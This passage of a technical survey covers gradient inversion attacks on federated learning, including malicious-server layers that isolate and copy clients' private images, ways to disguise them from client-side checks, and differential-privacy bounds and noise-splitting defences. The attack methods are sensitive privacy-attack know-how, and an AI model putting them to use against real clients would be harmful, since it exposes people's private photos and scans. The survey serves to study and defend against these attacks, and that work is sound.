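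A third approach cleans up the image after the attack. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) used an existing attack that separates the images mixed together in the gradient of a fully connected layer. They ran it on public images to collect about 106,000 pairs of originals and flawed reconstructions, then trained denoising models, one of them a diffusion model, to restore the originals. For batches of 256 photos without noise, the denoisers raised the average PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 decibels.

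With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001, the denoisers still helped, raising the PSNR from 12.1 to 13.3 decibels for batches of eight, although SSIM fell slightly. At 0.001 the PSNR fell from 11.0 to 10.4, and at 0.01 the result was the same. Carletti and colleagues explain that the underlying attack had by then left nothing to restore. A denoiser that is given only the finished image can't recover information from the gradient that the search missed. The guided diffusion attack uses the gradient at every step, so it can use the diffusion model to interpret weak evidence.

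### Noise measured against the gradient

The same noise variance can be overwhelming for one network and minor for another, so most of these figures are hard to compare. Bouros and Liavas instead fixed the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the clipped gradient divided by the expected squared length of the noise, in decibels. At 0 decibels the gradient and the noise are equally long, and at −15 decibels the noise is about 5.6 times as long.

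Their attack looks for the flat space that contains all the images of a batch. Dividing by a bias gradient close to zero magnifies the noise, so they weighted each neuron by its squared bias gradient. Noise also tilts the estimated space, so the true images no longer lie exactly in it. A search that could leave the space at a small penalty did better than one confined to it. Noise also prevents the attacker from counting the images in a batch exactly, but moderate overestimates usually did no harm and often improved the result, at least without noise.

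The tests used batches of 32 images, a clipping limit of 1 and Gaussian noise. On a small fully connected network that classified CIFAR-10 photos, some images in a batch remained recognisable down to about 0 decibels. On VGG-16, a much larger convolutional network, some ImageNet photos remained recognisable down to −15 decibels. The search that could leave the space generally beat the older attacks in the comparison.

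DP-SGD expresses the amount of noise as a multiplier of the clipping limit. The multiplier was 0.0046 for the small network and 0.0026 for VGG-16. VGG-16 had a much worse signal-to-noise ratio despite its smaller multiplier, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, and VGG-16 has about 138 million weights while the small network has about 1.8 million. After the usual division by the batch size, the noise has a length of about 0.2 for the small network and 0.94 for VGG-16. The attacker can discard most of that extra length, so neither number is a reliable safety threshold on its own.

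Some of the noisy reconstructions also looked washed out. In one batch, nearly all pixel values lay between 0.21 and 0.76. Bouros and Liavas stretched these values to the full range from 0 to 1, which usually improved LPIPS slightly. An attacker can do this without knowing the original images.

### The same image in many rounds

A client that trains on the same images in every round gives the attacker a new noisy gradient each time. Because the weights change between rounds, these aren't noisy copies of one gradient, which the attacker could average over 100 rounds to cut the noise variance 100-fold. The attacker can instead search for one image that fits all 100 gradients, using the weights from each gradient's round. In the Bayesian account, this means adding up the log-likelihoods of the rounds.

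For a fully connected layer with known error signals, the least-squares error after several rounds is

MSE = noise variance / (‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …),

with one term per round. If ‖δ‖ is 0.1 in each of 100 rounds and the noise variance is 0.01, the MSE falls from 1 to 0.01, so an image that was completely hidden becomes clearly visible. The gain is smaller when the error signals shrink during training. If ‖δ‖ halves every ten rounds, even 100 rounds contain only as much information as about eight rounds at the starting level, and the MSE stays near 0.13. With Laplacian noise, absolute differences would again roughly halve these figures.

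An attacker can also reconstruct the data separately in each round and average the results, as *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes for location records. Each reconstruction starts from the previous round's result. Averaging reduces errors that differ from round to round, but not errors that every round shares, such as the blur from a smoothness penalty.

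The total ε also grows over the rounds. The simplest accounting adds up the ε of each round, so 0.1 per round becomes 10 after 100 rounds, which is too high to rule out near-certain identification. Under tighter accounting, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when each round's ε is small. This corresponds to averaging, which lowers the standard deviation of the noise tenfold over 100 rounds.

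A client's exposure depends on how often it takes part. When Google trained its Japanese keyboard model, a phone joined about two of the 3,000 rounds on average. A hospital in a group of three would normally join every round, and if it computes one gradient over all its images, that gradient covers the same images each time. If it draws random batches instead, the attacker first has to work out which rounds include a given image.

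### Plausible but wrong images

A strong prior produces a convincing picture even when the gradient contains almost no information. In the Bayesian formula, the gradient gets less weight as the noise grows, until the most probable image depends on the prior alone. A generator trained on faces then returns a typical face, and a viewer may mistake it for the client's.

Baglin and colleagues point this out for an earlier attack that searches with a GAN. Its images were coherent and belonged to the right class, but they weren't the private photos. The attack's SSIM was 0.164 without a defence and stayed between 0.148 and 0.164 with noise, clipping, pruning or PRECODE, which suggests that the gradient had little influence on the images.

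Upscaling faces has a similar problem. In a second experiment, Carletti and colleagues reconstructed faces at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them to 128 by 128 with their diffusion model. The enlarged face has 16 times as many pixels, so the model supplies most of the fine detail from what it learned about other people. On average, the results were closer to the real photos than those of the original attack, with an SSIM of 0.89 against 0.84. But a higher average score doesn't guarantee that a particular mole or scar was in the photo.

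Errors introduced by the generative prior matter less to an attacker who only wants to know roughly what a photo shows than to one who wants to identify a person or read a diagnosis. A model trained on healthy chest X-rays might remove a suspicious spot, and one trained on sick patients might add one. Running the attack several times from different random starts would reveal details that change from run to run, but not mistakes that the prior makes every time. To find those, the attacker would have to repeat the search with a generative model trained on other images and see which details remain.

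## When the server alters the model

The attackers described so far had to work with whatever gradient the client's network produced. The operator of a malicious server can instead choose weights that make individual images stand out in the gradient of a large batch. Noise that would hide an image in an ordinary gradient can then be far too weak, unless the client also clips the gradient.

### Sorting images by brightness

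Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives an exact copy of an image if no other image in the batch activates that neuron. If the server has not altered the model, an attacker has to rely on such neurons occurring by chance. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robbing the Fed* how a server's operator can create them by placing a specially prepared fully connected layer in front of the client's network.

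All neurons in this layer have the same weights, which measure some simple property of the image, such as its average brightness. Only their biases differ, and each bias acts as a cutoff. A neuron with a cutoff of 0.4 responds to every image brighter than 0.4. Two neurons with neighbouring cutoffs therefore respond to the same images, except for those whose brightness lies between the two cutoffs. If there is only one such image, the attacker can subtract one neuron's gradients from the other's and then divide:

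image = (difference of the weight gradients) / (difference of the bias gradients).

This works only if an image has the same error signal at every neuron it activates. The operator ensures this by giving all the neurons identical connections to the next layer.

Suppose a batch contains the two-pixel images (0.2, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.7), with error signals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average brightnesses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

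| Cutoff | Images that activate the neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All three | (0.41, 0.33) | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Second and third | (0.39, 0.29) | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Third | (0.27, 0.21) | 0.3 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0.02, 0.04) and 0.1. Dividing (0.02, 0.04) by 0.1 gives the first image, (0.2, 0.4). The other two images can be recovered in the same way.

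Fowl and colleagues put 128 such neurons in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered a batch of 64 ImageNet photos with an average PSNR of 75.75 decibels. They calculate that 156 neurons are enough to recover half of such a batch exactly, assuming that every way of distributing the images over the cutoffs is equally likely. If each image instead falls between two cutoffs independently of the others, its chance of being alone there is (155/156)⁶³, or about 67%, so their formula somewhat underestimates how many images can be recovered.

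Larger batches need more neurons, but an operator who wants only one image needs just two. Fowl and colleagues chose a brightness range so narrow that, on average, exactly one image falls within it in one batch out of four, however large the batch. This let them recover a photo of a minibus from the average gradient of 16,384 photos, clearly enough to read its number plate. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, since it only makes the batch bigger. It does hide which client the photo came from, unless the photo itself reveals that.

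### Why fixed noise protects less

Noise of a fixed size loses its effect when the server's operator makes the error signals larger. Suppose an image is alone between two cutoffs and has the error signal δ. The subtraction adds up the noise of two neurons, so even an attacker who knows δ has an expected error of

MSE = 2 × noise variance / δ².

With a noise variance of 0.01 and an error signal δ of 0.1, the MSE is 2, and the image is not visible at all. But δ is proportional to the weights that lead to the next layer. If the operator makes those weights 100 times larger and the rest of the network reacts as before, δ becomes 10, and the MSE falls to 0.0002 (a PSNR of 37 decibels) even though the client adds the same noise.

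### Different models for different clients

With 100 clients and 64 images each, secure aggregation gives the server a sum over 6,400 images. These attacks typically use four neurons per image, so the layer would need 25,600 neurons. Such a layer also fails under FedAvg because its cutoffs are so close together that the operator has to use very large weights, and training then changes those weights by amounts too small to register in 32-bit precision.

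LOKI, the attack by Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, avoids both problems by sending each client a different model. The operator inserts a convolutional layer, with three kernels reserved for each client, before the fully connected one. In the first client's model, the first three kernels copy the red, green and blue channels of the image, and all the others output zero. In the second client's model, the next three copy them, and so on. A weight whose input is always zero has a zero gradient, so each client's nonzero weight gradients occupy a separate block. Adding up the updates leaves these blocks intact, and 256 neurons are enough for any number of clients.

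The bias gradients of different clients do still mix. The attack therefore leaves them out, at the cost of the brightness errors described earlier.

After a single FedAvg round with 100 clients and five passes over the data, Zhao and colleagues recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 CIFAR-100 images, or 83%. The best earlier method recovered 50 images. The position of the block also shows which client each image came from, so secure aggregation no longer provides anonymity.

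Local training steps made reconstruction easier here, although they usually make it harder. After an image activates a neuron, the training step changes the weights, and the operator can make this change large enough that later images no longer activate the same neuron. Strengthening this effect raised the share of recovered images from 73% to 85% in one test.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack on a single client that added Gaussian noise to its update. They tried standard deviations from 0.001 to 5, and some images still leaked at every level below 5. A standard deviation of 5 is a variance of 25, 2,500 times the variance of 0.01 that stopped DLG in 2019. They note that this much noise would also destroy the model's accuracy. They describe no clipping, so an operator could strengthen the signal freely in this test.

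### No change of architecture

An extra layer at the front of a network is easy to notice. Many image classifiers already have a fully connected layer further back, but it receives features instead of pixels. An operator can set the convolutional layers to copy the image to that layer. However, clients usually rescale pixels to average zero, so about half are negative, and the ReLU sets those to zero.

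*ARES*, published in March 2026, describes a way to recover the missing half. The attack changes only the weights:

1. The operator gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the later ones to copy their input.
2. The fully connected layer sorts the images by cutoffs, as in *Robbing the Fed*.
3. Subtraction and division return the features of each image, some of which the ReLU has set to zero.
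4. The attacker searches for an image that would produce these features and that consists of as few frequency components as possible.

The last step works because most photos need only a small share of the possible frequency components, a property that JPEG compression also exploits.

Without added noise, images reconstructed from batches of 32 ImageNet photos had an average PSNR of 104.89 decibels. That is a typical pixel error of 0.000006 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file would give exact copies. For batches of 256, the average was 41.61 decibels. Combined with LOKI's separate kernels, the attack reached 53.7 decibels on the summed update of ten clients with 320 images in total.

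*Robbing the Fed* scored only 16.58 decibels in the same comparison with batches of 32, but the researchers had placed its layer after the convolutional layers. Fowl and colleagues designed the layer for the front of the network, where it did far better.

The attack works without a change of architecture only if the client already uses a suitable network. The network in the experiments had two convolutional layers that kept the image at full size, followed by a fully connected layer with 1,024 neurons. For photos of 224 by 224 pixels, that fully connected layer would have about 1.2 billion weights. Standard classifiers such as ResNets shrink the image to a short list of features before the fully connected layer, and recovering those features exactly is much less useful than recovering the image.

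### Epsilon 10 in the ARES test

*ARES* also tests the attack when clients add Laplacian noise. With an ε of 10 and batches of 32 ImageNet photos, the reconstructions still had a PSNR of about 20 decibels, clear enough to recognise what they showed. Smaller values of ε significantly reduced training accuracy. Taken at face value, these results mean that Laplacian noise with a formal guarantee fails against a malicious server at any level that keeps the model useful.

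However, the ε of 10 can't be a real guarantee for these updates. If it were, an attacker who had a list of 22,000 photos (about e¹⁰) and knew that one was the client's could be at most about 50% sure which one it was. Reconstructing 32 detailed photos without a list requires far more information than picking one photo from a list.

The accuracy results also imply that the noise must have been much weaker than an ε of 10 requires. Properly scaled Laplacian noise made even the 26,000-weight digit network of Mohammady and colleagues nearly useless at an ε below 1, and the network in *ARES* is thousands of times larger. *ARES* describes clipping followed by noise, but gives no clipping limit, sensitivity or scale b, so the cause of the mismatch is unclear. It presents its use of Laplacian noise as following *Robbing the Fed* and LOKI. But LOKI's noise was Gaussian, and Zhao and colleagues specified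 it by its standard deviation, without an ε. Fowl and colleagues did the same when they reported visible leaks at a σ of 0.01.

The 20 decibels are therefore good evidence that some amount of Laplacian noise left the images recognisable, but not that the noise at an ε of 10 did.

### An attack on clipped and noisy gradients

In *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough*, You, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked clients that clip their gradients and add Gaussian noise. They found that earlier malicious attacks fail in this setting because the gradients they produce have a very large norm. In those attacks, each image activates every neuron with a lower cutoff, so hundreds of copies of it appear in the gradient, and clipping shrinks them all.

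Their altered model contains several additions that counter this:

- The sorting layer passes on only its smallest positive output, so each image leaves a gradient at just one neuron.
- A segmentation network called Segment Anything finds the main object in the photo, and the model sets all other pixels to zero. These pixels add nothing to the gradient's length.
- The bias gradient appears 500 times with independent noise. Averaging the copies makes its error about 22 times smaller.
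- Some weights always have a gradient of zero, so what the client sends for them is pure noise. The attacker uses them to measure the noise level, and then sets any pixel that could be noise alone to zero.

A further layer records each image's average brightness, variance and total variation, and a final search adjusts the reconstruction to match these values.

The table shows the results for batches of 16 ImageNet photos. You et al. measured similarity with CW-SSIM, a version of SSIM based on wavelets, which break an image into patterns of different sizes and directions.

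| Protection | New attack: PSNR (decibels) | New attack: CW-SSIM | *Robbing the Fed*: PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | Exact copy | 1 | Exact copy |
| Noise only | 47.0 | 0.76 | 5.1 |
| Clipping and noise | 28.5 | 0.84 | 5.0 |

Random pixels scored 8.2 decibels and a CW-SSIM of 0.21. Clipping alone had no effect, because the clipping factor cancels in the division. The low scores of *Robbing the Fed* may partly reflect wrong brightness, since Fowl and colleagues point out that noise in the divisor distorts an image's scale but often leaves its content visible.

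The PSNR of 28.5 decibels overstates the quality of the images, because You and colleagues compared the reconstructions with the masked photos, whose black backgrounds match almost perfectly and lower the average error. If the object fills a quarter of the photo and contains all the error, its own PSNR is about 22.5 decibels. The object is still clear at that level, though some images in the batch weren't recovered at all. The printed MSE of 0.0002 for ImageNet is probably a misprint for 0.002, since 0.0002 would correspond to 37 decibels.

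Here the ε was also 10, and the researchers do explain how they turned it into noise. They used

σ = 2cC / (mε),

with a constant c of 1, a clipping limit C of 10 and m = 1,000, the smallest number of images that a client holds. This gives σ = 0.002. Dividing by m would make sense if the client clipped each image's gradient separately and averaged over all 1,000. In the algorithm that You and colleagues describe, the client clips the combined gradient of a batch of 16. Replacing one image can then change the clipped gradient by up to 2C, or 20, which is 10,000 times σ. The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 50 million for that ratio.

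The constant is also too small, since the classical formula requires about 3.1 for their failure probability of 0.01. Even if the sensitivity had been right, the true ε would have been about 72.

You et al. followed published federated-learning schemes in this calculation, so clients may well be relying on the same formula. The attack shows that such clients are exposed, but not that local differential privacy with a true ε of 10 would fail.

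### What clipping does to the amplified signal

Clipping limits how far the operator can strengthen the signal. Larger weights produce a larger gradient while the noise stays the same, but a client that clips shrinks the gradient back to length C before adding noise. The operator can then control only what the gradient contains, not make it longer than C.

The attack on local differential privacy shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 16 photos of 224 by 224 pixels pass through a sorting layer with 1,024 neurons, and each photo activates about half of them. If the photos' contributions neither reinforce nor cancel each other, the layer's gradient is about 90 times as long as one photo's contribution at one neuron. Clipping the gradient to a length of 10 shrinks that contribution to 0.11. Noise with σ = 0.002 has a length of 0.78 at the same neuron, which is enough to hide the photo.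 If each photo activates only one neuron, the gradient is only four times as long as one contribution. The contribution then has a length of 2.5 after clipping, about three times that of the noise.

No choice of weights gets around the minimum from the earlier section,

MSE ≥ noise variance × ‖x‖² / C²,

where x is whatever enters the sorting layer. For a typical CIFAR-10 photo with a length of 27 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the minimum is 0.07 when C is 1 and 0.0007 when C is 10, or about 11 and 31 decibels. An ordinary gradient usually leaks much less than this minimum permits, because most of its length comes from layers that reveal little about the pixels. A malicious operator can design the model to get close to it.

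The operator can also lower the minimum by making x shorter, as masking the background does. Shrinking the photos inside the model would have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that images recovered after a layer that shrinks them lose resolution but still show their content.

Batch averaging doesn't protect a client that clips only its finished update, because the server can choose weights that let a single image use up the whole clipping limit C. If the client instead clips each image's gradient before averaging over B images, no image can contribute more than C/B, and the minimum mean squared error of a reconstruction is B² times higher for the same noise. A valid differential-privacy guarantee ε also holds against a malicious server, because it depends on the clipping limit and the noise, not on the weights the server chose.

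You et al. suggest clipping the weight and bias gradients by different factors, so that the factors no longer cancel when one gradient is divided by the other. This would probably spoil only the brightness of the reconstruction, because LOKI recovers images without using the bias gradients.

### Can clients detect an altered model?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that malicious attacks are inherently limited in practice and often detectable with basic monitoring. They propose a simple check before local training begins, though they doubt that realistic systems strictly need one.

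This is convincing for attacks that add parts to the network. LOKI adds about 80 million weights to attack 100 clients, and 98% of them are zeros. The attack on local differential privacy makes the client run an entire segmentation network. Clients that know which architecture they agreed to train can reject such models without any statistical analysis.

Attacks that change only the weights are harder to recognise. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for them that a client can run on its own. One test checks for neurons with nearly identical weights and for biases in sorted order, both of which ordinary training almost never produces. The others use the client's own images to compare the new model with the one the client last trained. A jump in the loss or a sharp drop in the size of the gradients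 suggests tampering.

They tried these tests on four recent attacks that leave the architecture unchanged, in 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients. The tests caught every attack. False alarms were rare in most combinations, but in one with ten clients they occurred in 34% of honest rounds, so each client would wrongly refuse to train about 68 times over 200 rounds. More conservative thresholds lowered the rate to 4%, or about eight refusals, and still caught nearly all the attacks.

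ARES appeared later and wasn't among the four. Every neuron in its fully connected layer has the same weights, and the biases are ordered by their cutoffs, so the first test should detect it easily.

However, the attacks in these experiments were not designed to evade the tests. Fowl and colleagues had pointed out that an operator could shuffle the neurons and mix in others with random weights, and small random changes to the identical weights would disguise them further. The operator also needs only one round for the attack, so the special layer can behave normally for most of the training, and a client that checks only occasionally could easily miss that round.

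One weakness of LOKI is that clients could discover that they received different models. One proposed version of secure aggregation derives each client's masks partly from the model it received, so the masks cancel only if all the models are identical. Zhao and colleagues respond that LOKI also works when every client gets the same model. It then recovers slightly fewer images and adds about twice as many weights to the model in total, and the operator no longer learns whose images they are.

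The tests of Carletti and colleagues require only a few extra passes over a client's data. On a phone, though, the training software often comes from the company that operates the server, and a dishonest operator could leave the tests out.

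## What the noise guarantees and how to lower its cost

The experiments so far show which attacks fail against a given amount of noise, but a better attack could succeed against the same amount. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn. If a client's message satisfies ε-differential privacy with an ε of 10, seeing it can multiply the odds of any candidate image by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An attacker who gave an image a one-in-a-million chance beforehand could then give it at most about a 2% chance.

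### From epsilon to a success rate

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this into a limit on reconstruction. Their attacker knows every training image except one, and knows how probable each possible image is. A reconstruction succeeds if its error, by whatever measure the analyst picks, is below a chosen threshold. Let κ be the success rate of the best blind guess, made without seeing the message. Then

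success rate ≤ κ × e^ε.

The proof is short:

1. For each possible private image, take the set of messages that would lead the attacker to a successful reconstruction.
2. Replace the private image with some fixed image. By the definition of ε, the probability of each set shrinks at most e^ε-fold.
3. The message now has nothing to do with the private image, so the attacker is guessing blind and succeeds with probability κ at most.

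The value of κ depends on what the attacker wants. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a car photo in which only the number plate matters. A plate with four digits has 10,000 possibilities, so κ is 0.0001. An ε of 5 limits the attacker's chance of success to about 1.5%. At an ε of 10 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. A tighter bound for N equally likely candidates, e^ε / (N + e^ε − 1), gives 69% at the same ε.

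A secret with many independent parts is much safer. Suppose the attacker knows only that a vector of 3,072 pixel values has a length of at most 1, and counts any guess within a distance of 0.5 as a success. A blind guess then succeeds with probability 0.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, and even with an ε of 2,000 the attacker has practically no chance. Balle and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why very large values of ε can still prevent reconstruction. But photos are far more predictable than random numbers, so reconstruction becomes possible at a lower ε, and nobody knows exactly how much lower.

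*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) describes another weakness of the formula: it depends on the easiest image to guess. If one scan in ten is nearly blank, κ is at least 0.1 and the limit reaches 100% at an ε of 2.3, even though the attacker may want a rare scan. The odds version at the start of this section avoids this problem because it applies to each image separately. Balle and colleagues point out that a limit for every possible message requires pure ε-differential privacy, which Laplacian noise provides and Gaussian noise doesn't. This is an advantage of Laplacian noise if ε is small enough for the limit to be useful.

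Both versions protect one image at a time. If an attacker only needs to match any one of n images, the limit is n times higher. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) covers this case.

### Picking the image from a list

In *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023), Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues derived exact limits for both types of noise. For a single message with Laplacian noise, the limit κe^ε is exact while κ is below e^(−ε)/2. Above that, and up to a κ of one half, the exact limit is 1 − e^(−ε)/(4κ). So the 2% limit for a one-in-a-million guess at an ε of 10 can't be lowered without further assumptions. They found no closed formula for Laplacian noise over many rounds, so that limit has to be calculated numerically.

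For Gaussian noise over T rounds, the limit is

1 − Φ(z − √T × Δ₂ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability κ. For a one-in-a-million guess, z is 4.75. If Δ₂/σ is 0.1, one round raises the chance to 1.6 in a million and 100 rounds raise it to about 87 in a million.

Hayes and colleagues tested how close an attacker can get to these limits. Their attacker has a list of candidate images and every noisy gradient from training. For each candidate, the attacker computes the clipped gradient, takes its dot product with the noisy gradient, and adds up the results over all rounds. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest total. When they trained the last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and gave the attacker ten candidates, the attack's success rate nearly matched their theoretical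 limit. In the table, the accuracies are theirs and the last column comes from the Gaussian formula above, for a failure probability of 0.00001.

| ε | Model accuracy (%) | Highest chance of picking the right image out of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 76 |
| 100 | 91.3 | almost 100 |
| No noise | 93.9 | 100 |

The same ε can also allow quite different risks. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 and varied the probability that each training step used a given image. The upper limit on the chance of reconstruction was about 20% when that probability was 1%, and about 35% when each step used nearly all the images.

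Picking the right photo from a list of candidates is far easier for an attacker than rebuilding it. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, clipping the gradient to a length of 1 and adding noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a pixel error of 7.4, which left nothing of the photo visible. With the same noise, the right candidate scores about 1 and an unrelated one about 0, and the noise changes each score by only about 0.1. The attacker could pick the photo out of a million candidates almost every time, unless some of them had nearly the same gradient. Noise that prevents reconstruction may therefore not stop someone who already has a copy of a photo from finding out whether a client trained on it.

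### Limits on pixel error

Other researchers have derived limits on the mean squared error itself. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, proved one that covers ε-differential privacy and so also Laplacian noise. For pixels between 0 and 1, it is

MSE ≥ 1 / (4 × (e^ε − 1)).

This formula gives a minimum error of 0.15 at an ε of 1, but only 0.00001 at an ε of 10, which would allow a nearly perfect copy. It also assumes an unbiased attacker, whose guesses would average out to the true image over many draws of the noise. At an ε of 0.1 the formula's minimum is 2.4, yet an attacker who always guesses a grey square never has an error above 0.25. Any attacker who uses an image prior is biased, so this simple form doesn't apply to the generative attacks in the earlier sections.

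They derived a tighter limit from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a message changes when the image changes slightly. They calculated this limit separately for each image in private training with Gaussian noise. For a fully connected layer with known error signals, the limit is σ² / ‖δ‖², which equals the error of least squares. The same calculation for Laplacian noise gives b² / ‖δ‖², the error of the median. So when there are many neurons, an unbiased attacker can do no better against Laplacian noise than matching by absolute differences.

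Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) took the image prior into account. As Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, summarise it, the minimum total squared error is proportional to

d² / (F + d × λ),

where d is the number of pixels, F is the information that the defended gradient contains about the image, and λ measures how sharply the prior narrows down the image. The formula only needs the probability distribution of the defended gradient, so it can cover Laplacian noise as well. For the fully connected layer, with a constant of 1, the minimum per pixel is 1 / (‖δ‖² / σ² + λ). If the pixels are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.08, λ is 12.5. With ‖δ‖ = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, the minimum is 0.074. Without any gradient it would be 0.08, so the noisy gradient hardly helps. For real photos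 the limit is much weaker, because λ depends on the most predictable pattern in the images, and neighbouring pixels are very predictable.

Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues also describe a limit proportional to σd/m for two-layer networks with m hidden neurons and Gaussian noise. If the client also prunes a share p of the gradient, the limit becomes proportional to σd / ((1 − p)m), so pruning 90% of the entries raises it tenfold. Without noise, σ is zero, so the limit is zero however much the client prunes.

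*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, October 2026) gives the most informative numbers. It calculates how many bits of information the noisy training run can reveal about one image, and estimates from sample images how unpredictable the images are. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, then gives the smallest average reconstruction error that any attacker could reach with that many bits, even one who knows all the other training images, every noisy update and the full distribution of images.

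The guarantee is a lower limit on the attacker's error, expressed as a share of the error from the best blind guess, which is the average image. At an ε of 8, the attacker's root-mean-square error is at least 68% to 75% of the blind guess's, depending on which of four image collections is used, so the attacker's PSNR is at most about 3 decibels higher than the average image's. For celebrity faces at an ε of 16, the limit is 51%, or a gain of at most 6 decibels. The classifier's accuracy at that setting was 96.1%, one point lower than without noise. If the average face scores 11 decibels, no attack could average more than about 17. Individual faces can still leak more, since the limit applies only to the average over all faces.

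Bourne and Allison calculated the leak for Gaussian noise, but the rest of their method requires only the number of bits leaked. Under ε-differential privacy, that number is at most ε / ln 2, or about 14 bits at ε = 10. A detailed photo takes many thousands of bits to describe, so true Laplacian noise at that level would prevent its reconstruction.

| Result | What it limits | Noise |
|---|---|---|
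| Balle and colleagues | Chance of a close reconstruction | Laplacian, and Gaussian in a weaker form |
| Kaissis and colleagues | Chance of picking the right image from a list | Both, but Laplacian over many rounds only numerically |
| Hayes and colleagues | The same chance over a whole training run | Gaussian |
| Guo, Karrer and colleagues | Pixel error | Both for the ε version, Gaussian for the private-training version |
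| Chen, Gürsoy and Lei | Pixel error when the attacker has a prior | Any noise with a known distribution |
| Bourne and Allison | Average pixel or LPIPS error | Gaussian |

### Is a large epsilon good enough?

Researchers disagree about how large ε may be. *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that very large values can stop reconstruction attacks with a negligible loss of performance, and called it negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. Hayes and colleagues similarly found that an attacker without a list of candidates started to get good reconstructions only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

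*How to DP-fy ML* is stricter. It calls privacy strong at an ε of up to 1, reasonable up to 10 and weak above 10. Bourne and Allison note that the two levels above ε = 1 rest on common practice and experience with attacks rather than on a guarantee.

Much of the disagreement is about what the attacker knows and wants. A hospital worried about strangers reconstructing scans they know nothing about can reasonably accept an ε well above 10, because a scan contains so much detail. The same ε doesn't protect a patient if the attacker already has the scan, or if the secret is a diagnosis with two possible values. The case for a large ε also relies on attacks that failed, and earlier sections showed how quickly attacks improve once the attacker adapts to the noise. The results of Bourne and Allison are a better argument for moderate values such as 8 or 16 because they also hold for future attacks,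 but they don't support values in the thousands.

### Hiding only the sum

A client that adds noise on its own must add enough to hide its whole update. If the server sees only the sum of all the updates, each client can add just part of the noise needed.

Suppose n clients each clip their updates, and hiding one update at the desired ε requires noise of variance v in every entry. If each client adds that much noise, the sum of the updates has a noise variance of nv and the average has v/n. But one client can change the sum by no more than it can change its own update, so a total noise variance of v is enough to hide it in the sum. The noise variance in the average is then v/n², which is n times lower for the same ε. With 100 clients and v = 8, it drops from 0.08 to 0.0008.

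An attacker who sees only the sum gains nothing from this change, because the total noise is as large as the noise that a single client used to add. The other clients' gradients in the sum also make it harder to reconstruct any one client's images.

Someone still has to add the noise. A trusted server could do it after adding up the updates, but a curious server is exactly the party that the clients want to keep out. With secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum, each client can add a small share of the noise. This is easy with Gaussian noise, since n Gaussian shares of variance v/n add up to Gaussian noise of variance v. Laplacian shares don't add up to a Laplace distribution, but shares from a gamma distribution do:

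1. A Laplace draw of scale b has the same distribution as the difference between two independent exponential draws with mean b.
2. An exponential draw has the same distribution as the sum of n independent gamma draws with shape 1/n and scale b.
3. Each client therefore draws two such gamma numbers for every entry and adds their difference to its update. The sum over all clients contains exactly Laplacian noise of scale b.

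Each of the n clients contributes variance 2b²/n, for a total of 2b². Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so a real system needs a rounded version of this noise, and one exists.

A single client's noise share does not protect its update. A gamma variable with a very small shape parameter is almost always close to zero and occasionally large. With 100 clients, about 92% of the entries in one update would contain noise smaller than b/100. If the server saw an update before aggregation, it could read most of the entries almost exactly, and the noise in the rest would have little effect on an attack that matches absolute differences.

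Missing shares are dangerous for the same reason. If at least half of the clients drop out or pass their shares to the server, the remaining noise no longer gives a finite ε, because its probability density becomes infinite at zero. The clients can protect themselves by drawing larger shares, as if only two thirds of them would finish. This increases the variance by 50% if all of them do. A malicious server can also invent most of the clients, who then add no noise, so the clients need some assurance that the others are real.

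Laplacian noise remains a weak option for large networks even when clients split the noise among them. In the earlier example of a million weights, Laplacian noise had a standard deviation of about 2,800 per entry and Gaussian noise 9.7, while a typical entry of the update was 0.001. To bring the noise in the average down to 0.001, a project would need about 2.8 million clients per round with Laplacian noise and about 9,700 with Gaussian. Google's keyboard runs, with 6,500 phones per round, come close to the Gaussian requirement. With three hospitals, splitting the noise reduces its variance only by a factor of three for either type.

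### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Another way to lower the cost is to put the noise where it does the least harm to training. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, from November 2026, introduces a defence called NODE, which works as follows:

1. The client draws a Gaussian random number for every entry of its gradient.
2. It removes the part of this random list that points along the gradient, so that the rest is at right angles to it.
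3. It stretches the rest to a fixed multiple of the gradient's length and adds it to the gradient.

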